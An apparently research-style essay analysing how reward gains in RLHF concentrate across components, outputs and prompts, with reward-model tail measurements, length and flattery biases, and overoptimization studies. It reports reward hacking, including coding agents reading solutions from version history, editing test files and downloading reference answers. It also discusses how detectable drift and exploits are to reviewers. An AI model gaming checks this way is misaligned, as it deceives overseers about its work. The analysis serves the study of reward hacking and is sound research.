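| Tilt t | Penalty β | Share of the Gaussian with variance 25 | Share of the exponential with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
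| close to 0 | very large | 57% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 57% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 57% | 34% |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 57% | 84% |
| 0.999 | 1.001 | 57% | 98% |

Reducing the penalty from 1.11 to 1.01 is enough to turn a fairly broad gain into one that comes mostly from a single component.

Dividing every component by its standard deviation under the base policy solves the problem of unequal variances, since all 20 Gaussian components then gain the same amount. It doesn't change the exponential component, whose standard deviation is already 1. That component gains t + t² + t³ + …, and the variance determines only the first term. The later terms depend on the skewness and other features of the distribution's shape, which rescaling doesn't change.

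### Easy components first

Many reward components can only be 0 or 1. Tilting multiplies the odds of earning such a component by exp(wt), where w is its weight. Suppose half of the base model's answers have the right format, 1% are correct, and these two properties are independent and equally weighted. At wt = 2, 88% of answers have the right format but only 7% are correct. At wt = 6, the figures are 99.8% and 80%. The format component rises faster at first because its variance is about 25 times larger, but it soon approaches its maximum.

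Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, saw a similar order when they trained models on competition mathematics. Each answer could earn one point for being correct and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness fell at first. The easy component isn't always the superficial one, though. *SAW* (2026) describes a tool-calling task in which correctness levelled off quickly while format continued to change.

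Reducing the weight of the easy component had little effect until the reduction was large. Liu and colleagues lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Under GRPO, this changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share.

Halving the weight would have changed the tilted policy much more. Training with equal weights reduced the share of overlong answers from 85.6% to 2.1%, which multiplies the odds of a short answer by about 280. Half the weight should multiply them by only about 17, leaving about 26% of answers too long. This calculation ignores differences between problems and any interaction with correctness, but the discrepancy is large enough to suggest that the trained models were not close to the KL-penalized optimum.

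### Components that rise together

When components are dependent, the early gain of Ci is t times its covariance with the total. That covariance is the sum of Ci's covariances with every component, including itself. For jointly Gaussian components, this is exact at any t. If 20 components each have variance 1, five of them have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, and all other correlations are zero, those five supply 58% of the gain, compared with 25% if they were uncorrelated. Rescaling can't correct this because it leaves correlations unchanged. A component with a negative covariance with the total falls, even though it is added to the reward with a positive sign.

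The components of Hu and colleagues' coding reward are dependent, because a program with invalid syntax can't compile, run or pass its tests. Correcting one syntax error can therefore earn the rewards for syntax, compilation and running at once, a total of 0.35.

In *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, Foss and Richards (2008) study heavy-tailed terms that become independent once some shared quantity is known. They distinguish two principles for a pair of terms whose sum exceeds a high level x. Under the principle of the big jump, at least one term almost certainly exceeds x. The principle of the *single* big jump also requires that the probability of both exceeding x be negligible.

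In one of the paper's examples, every term is the sum of an independent part and a shared part, both with power-law tails. The paper's conditions for a single big jump hold only if the shared part has the lighter tail. Suppose there are 20 components, the independent parts have tail x^(−3), and the shared part has tail x^(−2). The total can exceed x when the shared part exceeds only x/20, which happens with probability 400/x². For x = 10,000, this probability is 4 in a million, while the probability that one of the independent parts exceeds x is about 2 in 100 billion. When the shared part is large, each component supplies about a twentieth of the excess, so the gain looks broad even though it has a single cause, such as a writing style that misleads the judge on every criterion.

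Even a shared part with a lighter tail can be the more likely explanation for a moderate total. If its tail is x^(−4), it produces an excess of x with probability about 160,000/x⁴, compared with about 20/x³ for jumps in the independent parts. The independent parts therefore become the more likely explanation only when the excess is above about 8,000.

A large sum can come from one component jumping alone or from several jumping together. Foss and Richards consider two terms with tail exp(−x^b), which share an exponent b drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When b is very close to 0, each term exceeds even a huge x with probability of about 0.37, so both often do. Given that one term exceeds x, the probability that the other does too tends to about 0.22. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, which would make it greater than 1.) When the sum is large, both terms exceed x about one time in eight.

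### Normalizing components separately

GRPO compares a group of outputs for the same prompt by subtracting their average reward from each output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training raises or lowers that output's probability.

With this normalization, an output in a group of 16 has an advantage of at most 3.75, however large its reward is. But if one reward is far larger than the rest, the other 15 outputs all have advantages close to −0.25, so training barely distinguishes between good and bad answers among them.

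Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalizes each component within the group before adding them, then rescales the sums across the whole batch. Because the components are normalized separately, an extreme value in one no longer hides differences in the others. GDPO also preserves information that GRPO loses even with ordinary rewards. For example, GRPO gives two outputs advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether they earn 0 and 1 points or 0 and 2 points. If the 2 points come from separate components, GDPO's advantages before the batch rescaling are twice as large as they are for 1 point.

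In a tool-calling task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting over five runs with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. A different model of the same size solved 29.8% of AIME problems before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. GDPO reduced the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5% with little loss of accuracy.

Repeated normalization also makes a light-tailed component, such as the exponential one, dominate more slowly. Tilting raises its standard deviation along with its mean, so dividing by the current standard deviation weakens each further tilt. In an idealized version with many small steps, the exponential component has gained exp(s) − 1 when each Gaussian component has gained s. At s = 0.99, its share of the total gain is about 8%, compared with 84% under a fixed scale. Its share still grows, reaching 61% at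 s = 5.

When all outputs score nearly the same on a component, dividing by the very small standard deviation magnifies noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that omitting this division improved both quality and diversity when a learned reward model scored the outputs. But in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, the same change led to correct formatting in 0% of outputs.

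Hu and colleagues change the normalization differently. The variance of the total reward is the sum of all the covariances between components, and in their three-component illustration one component's variance makes up 91% of that sum. They replace the covariances with correlations but still divide the original total reward by the result. Within one prompt, the advantages therefore keep the same proportions, and the component with the largest spread still has the most influence on which outputs training reinforces. The method does change how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

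Their results show the difference between easy and hard components. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 34 of 228 held-out programming problems, and 80.7% of its programs ran without errors. After training with GRPO, 85.5% of its programs ran without errors, but it solved only 36 problems. With GDPO it solved 37. With their method it solved 55, and the share of programs that ran without errors stayed at 80.7%.

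### Caps and saturating transforms

Capping the components limits the effect of their tails. If the exponential component can't exceed 10, its share of the gain at t = 0.99 is 19% instead of 84%, and its share is at most about 22% at any tilt. But a cap limits only how much one exploited component can contribute. Several components can still reach their caps together, just as capped heavy-tailed terms produce a large sum through a few jumps.

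In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) put a smooth ceiling on rewards. Their reward models learn from pairs of answers, and the difference between two rewards gives the log-odds that people prefer one answer to the other. For each prompt, they choose a reference reward that represents a good answer. The transformed reward is the logarithm of the probability that people prefer an answer to one with the reference reward, so it can't exceed zero, however large the original reward is.

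Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, tilting the base policy by the original reward multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10, while tilting by the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01.

Adding transformed rewards multiplies the probabilities. If judgements of different properties are independent for a given answer, the product is the probability that the answer is good in every respect. An answer with probabilities of 90% for helpfulness and 90% for harmlessness has the same total original reward as one with 45% and 99%, but its product is about 1.8 times as large, so the transformed sum is higher for the balanced answer.

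Wang and colleagues tested this with a small PaLM 2 model, reward models of 220 million parameters, and larger models as judges. With the transformed sum, more answers improved on both helpfulness and harmlessness at every level of KL divergence they compared. The gain also appeared at low divergence, where they saw little reward hacking, so it probably came from balancing the two goals as well as from limiting extreme rewards.

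The transform depends heavily on the reference. If the reference is too low, rewards stop growing while answers are still poor, and if it is too high, the transform has almost no effect. Using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than the original reward. An answer that exploits a reward model can still receive nearly the maximum score, although a more extreme exploit adds little.

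### Requiring every component to be good

A stricter rule uses the lowest component as the reward. The minimum exceeds x only if every component does, so it is light-tailed if even one component is, whether or not the components are independent. However, the minimum is very sensitive to errors that make a component too low. If 20 components should all have the same score but have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, the lowest is about 1.9 too low on average. Training then responds mostly to whichever component has the most negative error.

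Rubrics usually take a weighted average instead, so an answer can make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose an essential criterion has weight 5 and ten minor ones have weight 1 each. An answer that meets only the minor criteria scores 67%, while one that meets the essential criterion and four minor ones scores 60%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this compensation as a route to reward hacking, and considers grouping criteria so that an answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

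*Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the rubric unchanged but scores outputs on a random selection of its criteria. If the selection omits every criterion equally often and the reward is the sum of the scores, the expected reward of each output shrinks by the same factor. This changes the KL-penalized optimum in the same way as a stronger penalty, so any other benefit would have to come from how training proceeds.

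Liu and colleagues also tried making one reward conditional on another, so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was correct. To see the expected effect, suppose 10% of the base model's answers are correct and half are short, independently, and each reward has weight 1. At t = 2, making the length reward conditional raises the share of correct answers from 45% to 77% and lowers the share of short answers from 88% to 80%. The share of correct answers rises because only correct answers can now earn the length reward.

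The experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model showed changes in the same directions:

| Training | AIME accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The test used the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems, so differences of a few percentage points in accuracy are uncertain. Changing the weight of the conditional reward had a more predictable effect on length than changing that of the ordinary one. With the conditional reward, however, a model that rarely gets the harder reward receives almost no signal about the easier one.

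### Ensembles and missing components

An *ensemble* combines several reward models that measure the same quality. Suppose five models have independent errors with tail x^(−3). A single error exceeds 100 with probability one in a million. The average of the five exceeds 100 about once in 25 million cases, usually because one model has an error near 500, so the average still has a power-law tail with the same exponent. The median exceeds 100 only if at least three errors do, which has a probability of about 10^−17. If all five models share an error, neither the average nor the median reduces it.

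Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared ensembles of five reward models. In some ensembles the models differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, while in others they were also pretrained separately from different seeds. One test used best-of-n sampling to choose summaries, then used a bigger reward model to compare each chosen summary with one from the starting model. With the largest ensemble members, the chosen summary scored higher in 90% of cases when the members were pretrained separately and 87.3% when they shared pretraining, compared with an average of 85.3% for single reward models.

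Averages, medians and more cautious rules performed similarly, though the minimum was generally worse. If isolated extreme errors had been the main problem, the median should have been clearly better than the average. Eisenstein and colleagues did find shared errors, including a preference for answers in list form. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data but about half of the trained model's answers. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys later variants, such as averaging the models' parameters, and notes the importance of diverse reward signals.

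None of these rules can protect a quality that no component measures. Such a quality changes in proportion to its covariance with the total reward, so it falls if the covariance is negative. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an example from medical questions, where training used a strong judge model. A panel of frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. *MetaRubric* (2026) addresses such gaps by revising the criteria during training in response to the model's errors.

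## Evidence on whether RLHF reward gains are broad or concentrated

When training raises a model's average reward, the gain can be concentrated in three ways. A few features of the text, such as length or formatting, may account for most of it. Most of it may come from a small share of the prompts, while answers to the others barely change. Or most of it may come from rare outputs with extremely high rewards. The theorems about heavy tails describe this third kind of concentration.

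A reward gain can be concentrated in one sense and spread out in another. Suppose a reward model gives 0.01 points for each token, and training makes every answer 80 tokens longer. The average reward rises by 0.8 entirely because of length, but every prompt and every answer contributes equally to the gain. Suppose instead that training leaves 99% of answers unchanged, and the other 1%, spread across all the prompts, gain 80 points each by exploiting many different flaws in the reward model. The average again rises by 0.8, but the whole gain comes from rare answers, and no single feature accounts for it.

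| Where the gain may be concentrated | How to measure it | Every answer 80 tokens longer | 1% of answers gain 80 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Attribute the gain to features of the text | Concentrated | Spread out |
| Prompts | Compare the gains on different prompts | Spread out | Spread out |
| Outputs | Estimate the tail of the reward distribution | Spread out | Concentrated |

The first example can occur with light-tailed rewards, since tilting shifts the whole distribution of outputs even when one component gains the most. Measuring the tail of the reward distribution therefore can't show whether one feature or many produced a gain.

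### The tails of reward models

The Hill estimator is a standard measure of how heavy a tail is. It takes the k largest values in a sample, divides each by the (k+1)th largest, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power-law tail x^(−α), the result is close to 1/α when k is a small part of the sample. For a light tail, it keeps falling as k shrinks. Researchers therefore plot the estimate against k and look for a flat stretch.

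Power-law and exponential tails can be hard to distinguish. In a sample of 30,000, the top 300 values give an estimate of about 0.20 for a power law with α = 5 and about 0.18 for an exponential distribution with mean 1. The top 30 values give about 0.20 and 0.13, with standard errors of roughly 0.04 and 0.02 respectively. Adding a constant to a reward also changes the estimate, although it changes neither the reward's tail class nor the policy that training favours. For example, adding 5 to every exponential value lowers the estimate from the top 300 to about 0.10.

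Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores from two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat, which are closer than random tokens to what a language model produces at the start of training.

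The rewards for the Llama sequences were approximately Gaussian, with a longer tail on the low side, and the Hill plot had no flat stretch. The Pythia model's rewards for random tokens also looked Gaussian. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify because the Hill estimate was about 0.20 at the highest values but fluctuated, and one outlier could indicate a heavy tail.

Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also used an adversarial search that repeatedly replaces tokens to increase the reward. After 1,000 iterations, the best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the base model. Its log-probability under Llama 2-chat was about −1,340, or −10 per token, which is roughly what it would be if every token were chosen uniformly at random.

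Returning the adversarial sequence 1% of the time would move a policy 13.35 nats from the base model and raise its average reward by only 0.026. (The paper's calculation has two sign errors, but its results are correct for a log-probability of −1,339.70 and an average reward of −0.3329.) Conditioning on high reward with the same divergence would keep the best 1.6 outputs in a million. If rewards are Gaussian, those outputs average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. With β = 0.1, the adversarial sequence would be worth producing only if its reward were about 134 above average, but its reward was only 2.6 above average.

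This is good but limited evidence against the exploits that would need the least KL divergence from the base model, in the two models tested. An exploit that doesn't appear in 16,000 samples could still have a probability as high as about 1 in 5,000. A policy that used such an exploit in a tenth of its outputs would have a KL divergence of only about half a nat. The adversarial search looked for high rewards without favouring sequences that the base model was likely to produce, so it could easily have missed a more probable exploit with a similar reward.

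The studies also measured the proxy reward U, not the error X. Kwa and colleagues argue that if U is light-tailed, X probably is too, because otherwise the heavy tails of X and V would have to cancel. But a light-tailed error can still cause harm if it depends on the true value V.

Zhang and colleagues say that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They found a heavier upper tail when they attacked Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 2025. With a KL penalty, the moment generating function calculated from the resulting rewards grew faster than a Gaussian's.

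That result doesn't show that the reward is heavy-tailed in the sense of Theorem 1. An exponential distribution isn't heavy-tailed in that sense, yet its MGF also grows faster than a Gaussian's. The theorem is also about the base model's outputs, whereas the experiment measured rewards under an attack. A policy that uses a learned exploit only some of the time produces a mixture of ordinary and very high rewards, which can look heavy-tailed even if neither group is.

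### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gain came from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO in three settings. WebGPT has questions that need long answers, and people labeled which answers they preferred. Stack has technical questions, and its labels come from users' votes. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers.

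"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" sorts outputs into groups that differ in length by at most 20 tokens, compares the average reward before and after training within each group, and averages the differences. The result estimates how much the reward would have risen if lengths had stayed the same.

| Setting | Average length before and after (tokens) | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share of the total |
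|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 and 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

In WebGPT and Stack, few outputs from before and after training had similar lengths, so the comparison uses only a small part of the data. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated it with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The shares at equal length were then 15%, 57% and 19%. The 57% in Stack may be partly due to a length limit, because the original answers were already close to the maximum.

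The small overlap in WebGPT also shows that nearly all the answers became longer. Almost the whole gain came from a single feature, length, but the entire distribution of outputs shifted rather than a few extreme ones producing the gain.

This method counts the effects of everything that accompanies length, including any useful information in the longer answers, as effects of length. To separate length from these other factors, Singhal and colleagues trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. They also sampled eight answers from the original model and kept the longest. The table shows how often language models acting as annotators preferred each method's answers to the original model's.

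| Setting | PPO, learned reward | PPO, length reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

By this measure, the learned reward was no more useful than a target length. But the annotators weren't simply choosing the longer answer. In WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and did no better than the original model's, while models trained with the length reward averaged 118 tokens and did better. Training with the length reward must therefore have changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and so led the model to write more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, the preference rates for models trained with the length reward fell to 53% in WebGPT and 51% in RLCD, but barely changed in Stack.

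Some of the extra reward brought no visible improvement. In WebGPT, rescaling the rewards during training reduced the average length from 230 tokens to 128 and removed about 43% of the reward gain, yet annotators still preferred the resulting answers to standard PPO's 49% of the time. The same change did worse in RLCD, where annotators preferred the resulting answers 41% of the time.

Singhal and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the reward models, whose scores correlated with answer length at 0.55 to 0.72. When they balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers were no more likely to be preferred, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. A form of data augmentation halved the correlation without reducing accuracy, so the model could be just as accurate while relying less on length.

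Correcting for length doesn't prevent other errors from growing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Adding a length correction changed how answer quality, as judged by GPT-4, varied with KL divergence. Quality still declined under strong optimization, and the correction may have made the decline worse. Smaller models, and those trained with tighter limits on KL divergence, relied more on length.

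### Lists, jargon and flattery

Longer answers often differ from shorter ones in other ways too, so a correlation alone can't show which feature a reward model prefers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrote the result without it, so both answers in a pair were the model's rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which answer was better.

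Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the same preference dataset and three commercial language models used as judges. On average, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs. The reward models' choices conflicted with the majority's in more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Across the five features, the amount of the feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

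List formatting gave a different result. The reward models scored the list higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred lists about as often, and the models disagreed with people in only about 15% of pairs. A higher reward from adding lists can therefore reflect what people prefer. This doesn't show that the models distinguish cases where a list is appropriate from cases where it isn't, because two judges who each chose the list independently at random 89.5% of the time would disagree in only about 19% of pairs.

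People chose the flattering answer about half the time. The commercial judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, while the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. Although the reward models' overall rate was close to people's, their choices differed from people's in about 41% of these pairs, not far below the 50% expected from guessing.

The training data may explain part of the bias. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. That small preference seems to have been enough for the reward models to learn a much stronger one than people showed in the controlled pairs. Further training on examples that penalized the exaggerated features reduced average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5% and barely changed results on a general test of reward models. Disagreement fell most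 for vagueness and jargon, but rose slightly for lists and flattery.

These tests show which features could raise reward during optimization, but not how much they raise it. They count which answer the reward model scores higher and ignore the size of the difference, which affects training. A feature's contribution also depends on how much it varies among the base model's outputs. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, list-form answers became more common with training, which is more direct evidence that training can amplify a preference of this kind.

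### How many features predict a preference

Testing a few chosen features can miss others that matter more. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a *sparse autoencoder* to find features automatically in seven preference datasets. This small neural network describes each example with a few active features from a larger set. Each example was the difference between the text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of two answers. The network had 32 features for each dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair.

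Movva and colleagues then used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. They measured accuracy with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The features scored 0.672 on average, while a reward model trained on the full text scored 0.766. They calculated that a handful of features per pair achieved about 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports a similar pattern in six datasets, where 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal.

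Users could reasonably want many of these features. In one dataset, direct and relevant answers won 36 percentage points more often than others of the same length. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, formatting such as headings and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points. Refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, and many of the refused requests were harmful. The preferences also varied between datasets. Jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants.

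The estimates for individual features are correlational, but Movva and colleagues also tested one of them experimentally. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its performance on other tests stayed about the same. Much of the reward model's preference for unsafe answers therefore came from a small, identifiable part of the data.

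The 67% figure is a share of predictive accuracy on ordinary pairs, and the features' share of the reward gain can be very different. Optimization moves the model towards unusual outputs, where the part of the reward model that these features miss may matter more. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness might dominate preferences on those questions and text embeddings probably don't represent it well. Their results therefore don't show how much of a reward gain comes from more correct answers.

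We could attribute a gain more directly if the reward were a weighted sum of interpretable features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes such a model. The rise in average reward during training would then equal the sum over all features of each feature's weight times the change in its average activation. We would still need to interpret the features carefully. For example, one positively weighted feature is labeled "guidance and support", but the examples that activate it include polite closing remarks that offer further help. A model could increase this feature's activation by giving better guidance or just by ending every answer with such an offer.

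### Quality gains before overoptimization

The clearest evidence that optimizing a reward model can improve quality, at least at first, comes from an older experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the 100,000 comparisons it labelled, then optimized the outputs of GPT-3-type models against each proxy, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

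Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The gold score's gain was close to d(a − bd) for best-of-n and d(a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning, where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, so best-of-n would lose its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak. Reinforcement learning would lose its whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

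Gao and colleagues found that using larger proxies, or training them on more data, raised gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

The proxy scores give some indirect evidence about their tails. At high divergence they grew roughly in proportion to d, although a straight line didn't fit the whole range well. Under best-of-n sampling, the score grows almost in proportion to d if rewards are Gaussian, and roughly like d² if they are exponential. Since n went up to 60,000, the approximately linear growth suggests that the proxies' tails were closer to Gaussian than exponential down to about one output in 60,000.

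If the tails were light, heavy-tailed error can't explain why the gold score fell. Nor can independent Gaussian error, because the expected gold score would then keep rising with the proxy. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on true value, since outputs with a large error may also have features that people dislike. They allow for other explanations, including that OpenAI's reward models have heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

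The gold score rose at first, which shows that the proxy's gains were not all error. The size of the rise is less certain, because the gold standard was also a reward model. It had the same type of architecture as the proxy, so the two may have shared some errors that people would have noticed.

Tests of correctness measure improvement in a way that depends less on a judge's taste. In the coding experiment by Hu and colleagues, the best training method increased the number of solved held-out problems by more than half. GRPO added only two solved problems, while the share of programs that ran without errors rose by about five percentage points. Multiplied by their weights in the reward, these GRPO gains come to about 0.005 for passing tests and 0.012 for running without errors. Running without errors, the easier component, therefore contributed more than twice as much to the reward, although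 both amounts were small on the held-out problems.

### Exploited tests and differences between prompts

A reward for passing tests can't have a heavy tail if each output earns either 0 or 1. An exploit that appears in 1% of outputs can then raise the average reward by at most 0.01, so exploits can account for a large gain only if they are common. Suppose training raises the pass rate from 40% to 60%, and 5% of outputs now pass only because they exploit a flaw in the tests. If none did before training, exploits account for 5 of the 20 percentage points, a quarter of the gain.

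To calculate this share, researchers need to know how often exploits occur before and after training, and how often those outputs would have passed without the exploits. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, which reports disproportionate gains from hacked outputs, comes closer to measuring the share than the studies of length and style do. But its finding can't be applied to coding tests, where the opportunities for exploits and the reward for each one are different.

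An average exploit rate can also hide large differences between prompts. Tilting by the reward multiplies the probability of every passing output to a given prompt by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio of exploits to honest solutions. Suppose a base model exploits the tests in 1% of its answers to every problem. If it solves an easy problem honestly half the time, exploits make up about 2% of its passing answers. If it solves a hard problem honestly once in 1,000 attempts, they make up about 91%. Most of the total gain could then come from honest solutions, even if nearly all the gain on the hardest problems comes from exploits.

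The studies of length, style and overoptimization mostly report averages over prompts, so they can't rule out this kind of concentration. Measuring it requires several outputs per prompt before and after training. Suppose every prompt has a true gain of 0.8, and the rewards of individual outputs have a standard deviation of 1. With one output per prompt before training and one after, the 10% of prompts with the largest measured gains would appear to account for 41% of the total gain instead of 10%. With 16 outputs before and 16 after, the figure would still be about 18%. Researchers can avoid this error by using half of the outputs to rank the prompts and the other half to measure their gains.

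Even a real difference in reward gain between prompts need not indicate exploitation. For a pass/fail reward, a small tilt t raises the pass rate by about t · p(1 − p), where p is the original rate. If p is 50% on 20 prompts and 1% on another 80, the first 20 supply about 86% of the gain, only because the model already solves those problems often enough for training to reinforce its successes.

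## Whether diffuse drift is safer than a concentrated exploit

Diffuse drift is a small shift in many features of nearly every answer. In a concentrated exploit, most of the gain comes from a single flaw in the reward, often through a small share of the answers. Studies of RLHF have found gains that resemble each. Which is more dangerous depends on how much harm the answers do and how soon people notice, and the tail of the reward doesn't determine either of these.

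### Small changes and familiar answers

The argument that drift is safer has three premises:

1. Each change is small, so no single answer is much worse than before.
2. The answers stay close to those the base model already gave, where the reward model is most reliable.
3. If the error is light-tailed, some of the gain is true value.

The third premise also requires the error to be independent of the true value, or nearly so, and real reward models probably violate that.

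The first premise is true of each feature separately, but small changes can add up within one answer. If a text has 100 independent Gaussian features and each shifts by 0.1 standard deviations, each shift has a KL divergence of 0.1²/2, or 0.005 nats, and the total is 0.5 nats whichever way the features move. If quality is the sum of these features and each is equally likely to move up or down, independently of the others, quality typically changes by about 0.1 of its own standard deviation. If they all move in the harmful direction, quality falls by a full standard deviation, and the median answer is worse than 84% of the original ones. Training moves each feature according to its covariance with the reward, so the directions aren't random.

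The second premise depends on which model the answers stay close to. If ten successive updates each make the same shift, every new model is only 0.5 nats from the one before, but the last is 50 nats from the original, and each feature has moved by a full standard deviation.

Small losses also add up over many uses. Over a million answers, a loss of 0.001 per answer totals 1,000. An exploit in 1% of the answers does the same damage if each instance causes a loss of 0.1, and an exploit in one answer in a million does so, on average, if it causes a loss of 1,000. When losses add up, the expected harm is the same in all three cases, but how it is spread matters if a single large loss is irreversible. The rarest exploit has a 37% chance of never occurring in a million answers, but each time it does occur, it causes a loss of 1,000 at once.

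### Exploits that developers find and fix

The argument that exploits are less dangerous depends on someone seeing the exploit, recognizing it as wrong and removing it before it does serious harm. Coding provides good evidence for the first two steps. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists the shortcuts that coding agents took during the development of a training system. They read solutions from a project's version history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases, edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4%, and downloaded the reference solution in 1.9%. Each shortcut had a specific remedy, such as hiding the history, withholding the tests until grading or blocking network access.

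*Maco-RL* (2026) reports the same use of version history in a different training system. Its agents also copied solutions from build folders and parallel source directories. The developers removed these sources and protected the test files. The overlap suggests that developers can learn from exploits found in each other's systems. But blocking access to the version history alone wouldn't have stopped the copying, because the solutions would still have been available in the other directories.

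Some exploits do little damage beyond inflating the score. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on coding tests that accept some incorrect programs with training on cleaner tests. The leaky tests added 8.37 percentage points to the training reward, but performance on held-out problems differed by 0.20 points, within the margin of error. The experiment measured coding ability, so it couldn't show whether the model's behaviour changed in other ways.

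### What 100 answers can reveal

Suppose a developer knows how the features were distributed before training and checks 100 answers for the drift described above. The average of one feature over those answers has a standard error of 0.1, so a shift of 0.1 puts it about 1 standard error from its expected value (a z-score of about 1), which is unremarkable. But the sum of all 100 features has a standard deviation of 10 in a single answer, so its average over 100 answers has a standard error of 1. The drift shifts that sum by 10, which gives a z-score of about 10.

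The developer can detect the drift without knowing its direction by squaring the 100 z-scores and adding them. Without drift, this total averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. With drift, it averages 200. But if the 100 shifted features are among 10,000 measured features, the drift raises the average total only from 10,000 to 10,100, an increase of less than one standard deviation.

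| Test on 100 answers | Typical result, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One shifted feature | 1 |
| Sum of the 100 shifted features, direction known | 10 |
| Squared z-scores of the 100 shifted features, direction unknown | 7 |
| Squared z-scores of 10,000 features, of which 100 have shifted | 0.7 |

With 1,000 answers, the last figure rises to 7. More answers don't help if nobody measures the features that have shifted or anything related to them.

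Now suppose training raises the frequency of an exploit from one answer in a million to 1%. The KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, less than a fifth of the drift's. A sample of 100 answers contains no instance of the exploit 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 contains none 5% of the time. These figures assume a reader recognizes the exploit on sight. If readers recognize only one instance in four, they miss it in 78% of samples of 100.

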